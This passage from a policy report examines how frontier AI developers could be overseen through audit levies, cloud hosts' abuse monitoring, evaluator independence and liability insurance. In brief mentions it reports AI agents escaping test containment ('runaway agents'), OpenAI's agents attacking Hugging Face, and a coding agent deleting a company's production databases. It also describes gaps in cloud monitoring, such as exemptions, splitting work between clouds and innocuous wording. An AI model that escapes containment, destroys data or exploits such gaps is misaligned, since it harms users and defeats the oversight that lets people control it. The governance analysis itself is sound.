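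Under an industry levy, developers would still pay for audits, but no company would pay its own auditor directly. The levy needn't be large. If AAL-2 audits cost $1 million each, auditing ten developers would cost $10 million a year, and a company at the Illinois revenue threshold would contribute 0.2% of its revenue. A public agency could set the levy and assign the auditors, so that developers wouldn't control the total as they would in the pooled fund described earlier.

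Public funding removes developers from the decision entirely, but makes auditors depend on ministers and annual budgets. The same ten audits would cost about as much as the American testing centre's annual budget. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to check some of the world's richest companies.

Philanthropy already funds METR and can support new auditing methods before any law requires them. Because donations are unpredictable, they suit pilot projects better than audits that the law permanently requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay auditors, since insurers would lose money if an auditor understated a risk. The paper doesn't yet recommend a single way to fund audits because there is so little evidence.

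The Gujarat trial supports funding audits through a levy and having an outside body assign the auditors, since that comes closest to the package that worked. Illinois law already requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's costs of running the act from 2027. Legislators could extend that fee to cover the audits, and let the emergency management agency pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified organisations, perhaps those that California designates. A developer could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, as it can under the EU's rules, but would not get a veto.

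Choosing auditors by lottery requires several qualified organisations. If only two or three can audit a frontier model, and some of their staff have recently worked for the developer, the lottery may leave no real choice. Developers would also have to trust an auditor they hadn't picked with their secrets, so the agency would need to check each organisation's security before adding it to the list. The state could begin with narrower audits that more firms can do, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, and reserve the few specialists for harder judgements about risk.

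## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as hosts and shareholders of AI developers

A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, could stop a dangerous practice by switching off the computers a developer rents, whereas an auditor can only describe the practice. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the three largest clouds. Each rents computing to frontier developers, sells developers' models to its own customers and owns shares in at least one developer.

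A provider in this position could police the customers who use a hosted model, such as a fraudster who writes phishing emails with an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. It could also police a developer that trains models on its computers, as OpenAI does on Microsoft's. All three providers police customers, but none is publicly known to police developers for safety reasons. Providers also have different information about customers than about developers.

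| Information | About a customer using a hosted model | About a developer training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder, but often not the people who use the customer's app | The company that signed the contract |
| Payment | Cards and invoices, which can reveal fraud | A large negotiated contract |
| Computing volume | Number and length of requests | Number of chips and hours of use |
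| Network traffic | Where requests come from | Destinations and volumes |
| Content | Prompts and answers, unless the customer has an exemption | Normally none of the code, data or model weights |

Encryption limits the second job more than the first. A customer's prompt travels to the cloud encrypted, but the provider has to decrypt it before a hosted model can answer, and can run a filter at that point. A developer that rents whole machines can hold the keys to its own data, and some recent chips keep data encrypted even during computation. Privacy terms limit both jobs, because business customers want a promise that the provider's staff won't read their data.

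### Microsoft's checks on OpenAI models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, and runs these copies itself. According to Microsoft, they don't connect to ChatGPT or any other service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI can't see the prompts or answers. Microsoft therefore writes the rules of use, runs the checks and pays for them, while OpenAI contributes mainly the refusal training it gave the models beforehand.

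The first check is a filter that scans each prompt and answer in real time and blocks harmful content above a set level of severity. Customers can adjust the settings but need approval to disable the default filter completely, according to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. If a customer retrains a model on its own data, Microsoft tests the new version for harmful answers and decides whether the customer may deploy it.

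Microsoft also looks for patterns across a customer's requests. Its software gives a higher abuse score to a customer who produces a lot of severely harmful content or repeatedly tries to jailbreak the model. A second AI model may then review a sample of the flagged text. If that model's confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee can read the text on a secured computer, with a manager's approval. Microsoft emails customers when it confirms abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem. If they don't, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, it can suspend or end their access.

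This scoring works better against someone who tries every day to make obscene images than against someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen and words the question innocently, which leaves almost no pattern to detect. Microsoft's chance of stopping the second person depends on whether the filter catches questions that OpenAI's own training hasn't taught the model to refuse.

Customers with very sensitive data can apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring, though Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. If Microsoft approves, it doesn't store their prompts for review and its staff don't read them, but software may still check the text as it passes through. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept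 human review again. The exemption makes sense for a hospital that processes patients' records, but it would also cover anyone who stole the hospital's credentials.

### Monitoring on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS owns and operates the accounts that run these models, so the developers can't enter those accounts. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which no human saw customers' text. The newer version, from AWS's European edition, allows human review for one family of powerful models. Google Cloud has also introduced stricter rules for models it designates "Advanced AI". The table compares these rules, which may vary by region, with Microsoft's.

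| | Microsoft (OpenAI models) | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects abuse | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
| What the host keeps | Some flagged prompts and answers | Flagged OpenAI traffic and all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic, for up to 30 days | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; all Advanced AI prompts and answers for up to 30 |
| Who may read it | Microsoft staff | AWS staff, for flagged Claude Fable traffic | Google staff |
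| What the developer gets | No prompts or answers | No stored prompts or answers | Anthropic gets data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who can avoid storage | Approved customers | Eligible customers, but for Claude Fable only until 31 December 2026 | Customers with a master agreement, or with approval; perhaps nobody for Advanced AI |

Anthropic requires Google's customers to share their Claude Fable 5 data with it, but AWS doesn't pass on to Anthropic the traffic it keeps from the same model. Anthropic therefore has a chance to catch abuse that Google misses. Amazon's customers get more privacy, but Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to detect abuse. If an attacker split a project between the two clouds, Amazon and Google would each see half of it, and Anthropic would see only Google's half.

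The ordinary exemptions also favour large customers. By default, Google doesn't log prompts for abuse monitoring if a customer has a master agreement, the kind of contract that big companies negotiate. Such companies are easier to identify and have more to lose than an anonymous account holder, so a host has some reason to trust them. But a large company may have thousands of employees and many credentials that someone could steal.

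The exemptions are shrinking for the strongest models. Google requires a customer's administrator to accept extra safety terms before anyone on a project can use these models, and it doesn't let customers encrypt the abuse logs with their own keys. AWS plans to let some companies hold both the stored data and the keys. How much AWS can then check will depend on whether those companies can refuse to give it the key.

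### Cases in which Microsoft acted

Microsoft has used the courts as well as its filters. It noticed in July 2024 that a group was using customers' exposed credentials to enter its AI services, including the one that offers OpenAI's models, and it sued that December. The group had bypassed the safeguards and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images, such as sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the group's developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. As the host, Microsoft was well placed to act because it had the logs, had been wronged itself and lost no significant customer by suing.

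A second case involved a paying customer, Israel's defence ministry. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report it opened a second review, and on 25 September it said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity.

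Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails, which supported parts of the newspaper's story. So a host can enforce its rules without opening a customer's files, but in this case it apparently needed journalists to tell it where to look. The unit could also switch hosts, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

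Amazon went further in January 2021, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler entirely because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month. Amazon owned no part of Parler and earned little from it.

No host is publicly known to have restricted a frontier developer's computing on safety grounds. Known pauses have come from the developers, as when Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations in July 2026. Microsoft's record with OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that it would want to impose such a restriction. The two companies had a joint board that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, which Microsoft first denied and later confirmed. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been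 consistently candid with them, Microsoft offered him and his staff jobs within days. The directors had not accused him of a particular safety failure, but the offer made it much harder for them to keep to their decision.

### What a host can learn about training

A host can estimate the size of a training run without seeing any code. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. The chips do 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, so they reach 10²⁶, the Illinois threshold, after about 58 days. The host knows how many chips the developer is using and for how long, but may have to guess how busy the chips are. If it knows only that the figure is between 30% and 50%, it can still estimate that the run will reach the threshold after 46 to 77 days, which is accurate enough to identify a very large run.

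The host can't tell from this whether the new model is dangerous. It may not know whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, though the two tend to produce different traffic between machines. If a developer spreads its work over several clouds, each host sees only part of it, and a developer that owns its data centres has no host to watch it. Google trains its own models on its own cloud, so its cloud division can't act as an outsider in that case.

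Monitoring outgoing traffic may be more useful. Strange traffic revealed the UK AI Security Institute's runaway agents in July, and a host could look for similar signs on a developer's machines. It could then disconnect the machines involved from the internet, which would do far less commercial damage than closing the developer's account.

### How much the hosts earn from developers

Microsoft's filings show that it earned $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, nearly 11% of its $92.3 billion in sales (Infobae, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*, 2026). It had earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue in the September quarter than either Xbox or search and advertising.

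Microsoft's income from OpenAI combines cloud fees with a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split. TechCrunch puts the revenue share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI keeps paying the revenue share until 2030, up to a cap, but may use other clouds. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September 2026.

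Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024. Google owned 14% of the company, without voting rights, according to court filings that The New York Times described in March 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The following month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's AWS the same month. All three hosts therefore have a commercial interest in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon also have ties to OpenAI.

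### What it would cost to cut a developer off

If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would lose sales and damage its own investment. Suspending it for a quarter would put about $10 billion of revenue at risk. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, which it might struggle to pay if it couldn't serve its customers. If the suspension reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft's 24% stake would be worth $24 billion less on paper. Microsoft's total profit that quarter was $36.6 billion.

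Some of the loss would be temporary, because Microsoft could rent the idle chips to other customers while demand for them is high. But the suspension would also be less effective, because OpenAI can now buy computing from Microsoft's competitors. A host that acts alone may therefore lose a customer and only delay a dangerous project.

Microsoft's other customers, who bring in the remaining 89% of its revenue, give it a reason to suspend a dangerous model. Banks and hospitals might leave Azure if a model running there caused a disaster. A runaway agent could also attack the host's own systems. Whether self-interest would be enough depends partly on how likely a disaster is and how long the suspension must last. Suppose a disaster would cost Microsoft 20% of its other revenue for one quarter, or about $16.5 billion. If suspending OpenAI for that quarter cost $10 billion and was sure to prevent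 the disaster, Microsoft would gain only if the chance of disaster was above about 61%. If a one-week suspension were enough to fix the fault, it would cost about $0.8 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

All of these figures except the revenue are invented, and they leave out profit margins, the value of the stake and the harm to everyone else. Including the stake would make Microsoft slower to act. The comparison still suggests that hosts are more likely to impose short, narrow restrictions than a full suspension, and that they would tolerate risks that the public would not.

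Liability could give hosts a reason to act on what they know about a developer. A host that kept serving a developer after learning of a specific danger might have to defend itself in court, where the host's own warnings would be evidence. But liability could also discourage hosts from looking for dangers, unless the law requires them to. Reputational pressure from press reports and staff protests worked on Microsoft in the Israeli case, but the customer there was a single unit that brought in a tiny fraction of the revenue OpenAI does.

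### Identity checks and training reports

Because hosts have weak reasons to police developers, researchers have proposed making it a legal duty. The fullest early account is *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Heim and Janet Egan for know-your-customer checks modelled on banks' identity checks. Cloud providers would keep AI systems secure, keep records that governments could use, verify what customers say about their activities, and limit access for customers who break the rules.

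Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with information they already collect, such as billing records and the type and number of chips. Checking details such as what data went into a model would need the developer's cooperation or new technology. Under this plan a government would write the rules, so a provider wouldn't have to decide alone whether its biggest customer had become too dangerous. Competing hosts would face the same duty, so it would be harder for a developer to escape scrutiny by changing clouds.

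Few of these ideas have become law.

| Measure | Who must act | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers | Verify foreign customers, and report their training of large models that could help cyberattacks | No final rule is publicly known |
| US Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | Developers and owners of large computing clusters | Report every quarter on very large training runs and clusters | President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
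| California's SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a very large model, and be able to shut them down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ calculations | In force |

The Commerce Department could still revive the first proposal's identity checks, because they were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal's training reports were based on the later order that he revoked. Export law already restricts some hosting. In May 2025 the department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows a customer will train a model for certain Chinese military or weapons purposes.

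American hosts still appear to have no general federal duty to check what an American frontier developer trains. The January 2024 proposal wouldn't have changed this, because it covered only foreign customers. Identity checks also add little when the host already knows who the developer is, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. They would be more useful against a group that hid behind shell companies or split a large training run between accounts to stay below a threshold.

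SB 1047 came closest to giving hosts a real safeguard over developers, since it would have required hosts to have the technical ability to switch off a customer's training, but it did not specify when they would have to use it. Critics of know-your-customer rules object that they would burden harmless research, reveal business plans and push customers towards foreign clouds. A high computing threshold answers much of the first objection, as few organisations can afford 10²⁶ calculations. It does less to keep customers from moving to foreign clouds unless other countries adopt similar rules.

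### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Anthropic's search for evaluators

Ownership can also compromise an evaluator that has no cloud business of its own. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face's site to share over 3 million models. Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named Hugging Face among several organisations with which Anthropic was discussing evaluation work.

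Hugging Face has relevant experience, because it knows open models well and OpenAI's agents had attacked it in July. But Anthropic also wrote that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. After its sale to Nvidia, Hugging Face might own no Anthropic shares itself and so meet a narrow reading of that condition, even though Nvidia could lose money from a harsh report. The European Commission's rules for choosing experts address this more directly, because they require the Commission to consider shared owners.

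Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months. An analyst quoted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, called it "double exposed" to a slowdown in AI. It would sell fewer chips, and its shares in the companies that buy them would fall. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia's stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. A finding that justified slower AI development everywhere could therefore hurt Nvidia even if it did not concern Anthropic.

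The pressure could also work against Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* points out that Anthropic is using more of Amazon's chips, and Nvidia would prefer it to buy Nvidia's. Anthropic might worry that an evaluator owned by a supplier like Nvidia would learn about its chip plans, and could reasonably give the evaluator less access. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects Hugging Face to be "unnaturally incentivized to favor Nvidia" once Nvidia owns it. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to the whole industry, but that promise covers the platform and doesn't protect an evaluator's findings.

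Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in late 2025 because it didn't want a dominant investor to influence its decisions. But it already had ties to Nvidia and Google, which had both joined its 2023 funding round. Google is also a shareholder in Anthropic.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked how the deal would affect competition, including whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Approval would not settle whether Hugging Face could judge Anthropic independently, because the review concerns the deal's effect on competition. Anthropic could commission a short evaluation from Hugging Face before the sale closes, although the staff would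 already know who their next owner would be. For anything longer, Anthropic would do better to choose an evaluator whose parent company doesn't own Anthropic shares or sell it chips.

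## Insurers and the developer's own account of its risks

An insurer that covers an AI developer has to pay when the developer harms someone, so it gains if the developer is careful, whereas Microsoft would lose billions by holding OpenAI back. But the insurer risks only the amount it has promised to pay, and it gets most of its information about the developer from the developer itself.

### From application to claim

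Liability insurance pays compensation that a policyholder owes to other people. Suppose a developer wants cover in case its agents break into another company's computers. It fills in an application that describes its models, safeguards and past incidents. The insurer's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, study the answers, sometimes order tests, and set the premium. The contract lists the conditions the developer must meet and the losses the insurer won't pay for, called exclusions. The insurer may also inspect the developer while the policy runs. If a victim claims compensation, the insurer checks whether the contract covers the claim and, if it does, pays up to a limit.

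| Step | How it could make the developer safer | How it could fail to |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Staff have to find out which safeguards exist | Staff write down what the company already believes |
| Risk assessment | An outside test finds a fault | The insurer relies on the developer's documents |
| Premium | A better safeguard earns a discount | Careful and careless developers pay the same |
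| Conditions | The developer must keep test machines offline to stay covered | Nobody checks until there is a claim |
| Exclusions | The developer keeps the loss, so it has a reason to prevent it | The developer can't pay, and the victims bear the loss |
| Inspection | The insurer demands a repair before an accident | The inspector can't recognise the danger |
| Claim | The developer pays the first part of each loss itself | The insurer pays, and the developer changes nothing |

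Paying a claim transfers a loss without reducing it. Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of a loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes made such efforts outside their own contracts, as when American motor insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

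He also warns that an insurer wants to reduce liability, which is different from reducing harm. A company that destroys records of its negligence may owe less compensation without preventing any accidents. If lawyers are cheaper than safeguards, a liability insurer may prefer to pay for lawyers.

### Cover for frontier developers

The biggest developers hold ordinary company policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, but limits on AI-specific cover are small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower. No newer figure is publicly known.

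Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, says the leading developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. He has a business interest in publicizing this gap, but Anthropic described the same problem in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so the warning is not a forecast.

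Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed in its IPO filing that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without a cap.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI has considered insuring itself and might draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that belongs to the business it insures. A captive could reserve money for victims, and it creates little moral hazard because OpenAI would still bear the loss. But it adds no outside judgement. If OpenAI's managers wrongly believed a model was safe, their captive would probably set aside too little money. Trout would not let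 developers use a captive to satisfy a legal duty to insure.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

A shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers needs different insurance from the company that trained the model. Most businesses rely on older policies that don't mention AI, so insurers and customers may disagree about whether a loss is covered. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall into this "silent" category.

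Insurers are now preparing to exclude those losses. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard American policy wording released optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. These figures overstate how many insurers have decided to stop covering AI. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically, but it need not use the exclusions. The broker Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

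A broad exclusion does little to improve safety because it applies equally to careful and careless developers. A hospital that can't insure an AI agent may decide not to use one, but it has no reason to prefer a developer with better safeguards. A policy that covered only well-tested agents would give the hospital a reason to choose those agents.

Even cyber policies that cover AI may leave large gaps. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains that cyber policies usually assume an intruder. The agent had valid credentials, so an insurer might argue that no insured event had happened. A $5 million cyber policy may also provide only $500,000 of cover for AI.

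The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for agents in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. An auditor checks an agent against the standard, and an insurer can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

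This gives companies that build or use agents a reason to fix faults that cause ordinary losses, such as a customer-service agent that grants refunds it shouldn't. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe at a frontier developer. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor in AIUC. AIUC also has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. If insurers at Lloyd's bear most of the losses, their backing gives AIUC a reason to be careful only as long as they check its work and can withdraw.

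Specialist policies can also be narrow. Some cover only a named model in its declared use, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The second exclusion could remove most of the cover for current frontier models.

### The case for compulsory insurance

An insurer can't order a developer to delay a release. It can refuse coverage, but the developer can still go ahead if it is willing to operate uninsured. In an essay, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, therefore proposes a law requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance.

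In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to proposals for licensed private auditors because developers would choose and pay them. He compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers could shop around for a good rating. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could employ the same specialists an auditor would, or hire an independent evaluator who would answer to the insurer.

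Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers would set the safety conditions and reassess a developer when it began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights. A developer that couldn't afford the premium for a dangerous project would have to change or slow it. The developer would remain legally liable for harm even if it had passed an assessment.

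Oil shipping shows how powerful an insurance requirement can be. Most large oil ports turn away tankers without liability cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that cover for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS reports that Iran's oil exports plummeted. An AI insurer would have comparable power if the law required a developer to have a policy to operate.

Weil's main model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers founded in 1959. Nearly every state makes car owners buy liability insurance. Insurers pay when those cars hurt people, so they fund the IIHS to test how well cars prevent and withstand crashes. Weil argues that the IIHS tests honestly because the insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong.

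The comparison leaves out an important difference in who buys the insurance. Motor insurers sell policies mainly to drivers, so a carmaker that dislikes its IIHS rating can't take its business to a more lenient institute. Under Weil's plan, a frontier developer would be the insurer's own client, and an unusually valuable one. A closer equivalent to the IIHS would be a laboratory funded by the insurers of hospitals, banks and shops that use AI. Those insurers could see which models led to the most claims, and the laboratory could test public models without asking the developers. It would still know nothing about models that a developer uses only internally.

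Car insurers also learn quickly from millions of accidents, but EconoFact points out that insurers have no reliable record of large AI losses from which to predict future ones. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had long loss records, and that they can charge more when they are uncertain. He is right that insurers can set a price without much data, but a high price may be inaccurate, and it makes a developer safer only if it falls when the developer's safeguards improve.

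### Policy limits and rare harms

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is 0.001 × $500 million, or $500,000 a year, so its financial incentive reflects 1% of the expected harm.

That limits how much prevention the insurer will pay for. An audit that halved the chance of disaster would save the public $25 million a year on average, but the insurer only $250,000. If the audit cost $1 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to buy it for this risk alone.

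| Limit of the policy | Insurer's expected yearly loss | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, as Munich Re offers | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| $300 million, as reported for OpenAI | $300,000 | 0.6% |
| $500 million | $500,000 | 1% |
| $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most that any company can buy | $20 million | 40% |

One advantage of a low limit is that the developer still owes the other $49.5 billion if a court holds it liable, so the policy hardly weakens its incentive to prevent harm. That helps only if the developer could pay. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. Both have grown enormously since, but a disaster could scare off investors just when a company needed them.

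The insurer would care much more about smaller accidents. If the same model had a 2% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm, the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million, twenty times that from the catastrophe. Weil argues that the same precautions often prevent both, and he cites the broken containment in the Hugging Face attack. His argument is plausible for agents that escape a test, but less so for a model that can help design a pathogen, because there might be no small claims before a catastrophic one.

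Competition between insurers doesn't correct the mispricing of rare events either, because years without a disaster give as little evidence of an insurer's competence as of a licensed private regulator's. An insurer that charged half the proper premium would win clients and probably look as competent as its rivals for most of an underwriter's career. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. He would keep public oversight of those risks, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

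Insurers also have difficulty covering losses that occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a normal year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all 10,000 businesses use one model and a single fault causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer with $150 million in reserve would be ruined. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims arising from one AI provider's error. Some insurers now exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, which protects them but removes their financial reason to help prevent such failures.

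### Disclosure and Travelers v. International Control Services

In 2022 Travelers sold cyber insurance to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Hackers attacked it with ransomware that May. After investigating, Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for the server the hackers had attacked.

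In July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The company agreed the next month, so no court decided whether it had lied or misunderstood its own systems. Travelers avoided the loss, but it checked the company's answer only after the attack, even though a technician could have tested the login beforehand.

Rules on misstatements vary by American state, but an insurer generally has to show that a false answer mattered to its decision to offer cover or to the price. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a reasonable search for information before it applies. The insurer can cancel the policy for a deliberate or reckless failure. If the mistake was honest, it can cancel only if it would have refused cover. Otherwise, it may reduce the payment or change the terms. With liability insurance, cancellation can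 hurt the victims, who must then rely on what the developer can pay.

Underwriters are starting to ask for AI test results and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders, advises companies to negotiate terms under which a misstatement in these documents affects cover only if it was important and particular people knew about it. A risk manager could also limit a signed statement to their own knowledge, since they may not know what every product team is doing.

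These terms protect companies from losing cover over an honest mistake. They also reduce the incentive to look for risks, because a manager who doesn't investigate has less to disclose. An insurer could offset this by naming the checks the company must carry out before it signs.

Honest disclosure doesn't help if the developer is mistaken. Before July 2026, Anthropic could have truthfully told an insurer that it believed Irregular's hacking tests had no internet access. That belief was wrong, and the insurer would have shared it unless it had someone test the connection.

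Insurance can also affect what staff report inside a company. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage written reports.

### Cyber, motor and boiler insurance

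Cyber insurance gives little reason to expect that insurers will make customers safer by default. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) found that it had struggled to improve customers' security in practice. CSIS credits underwriters' requirements with shaping what companies did about security, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that insurers needed to control risk as well as price it. Companies may therefore have bought the protections listed on the insurance application without anyone knowing how well they used them.

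Insurers can find out which protections matter. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found fewer incidents among companies that had hardened their systems, for example by closing unnecessary access. But those companies may also have been more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that hardening prevented the incidents. It also doesn't show that buying insurance led companies to harden their systems.

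Fear of lawsuits can deprive insurers of some of the evidence they need. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers often take charge after a breach and tell investigators not to write a full report, because a victim's lawyers might obtain it. This leaves both the company and its insurer with less to learn from. A developer's lawyers could do the same after an AI incident.

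Motor insurance provides better evidence. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor how they drove in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once monitoring began. The insurer could measure their driving directly and didn't have to take their word for it. An AI insurer would need similar evidence, such as records showing whether a developer had kept its classifiers on. It would also need to offer a discount large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

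The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them. The inspectors looked for corrosion and cracks, tested safety valves, and could recommend a lower pressure or a repair before an explosion. Because the insurer had its own assessment of the boiler, the owner's opinion mattered much less. Insurers' inspections, better engineering and state safety codes all helped make boilers safer over the following century.

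An AI insurer could copy this method for some safeguards. Its engineers could check whether test machines reach the internet, try to get past a classifier, or see whether staff respond to an alarm. Inspecting a model for hidden dangerous behaviour would be much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure it as there is for the thickness of a boiler's wall. Inspection also costs money, which insurers have more reason to spend on a few large policies than on thousands of small ones. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. A frontier developer's policy could be large enough to justify regular inspections, but a shop's policy for its chatbot would not be.

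### Nuclear liability pools

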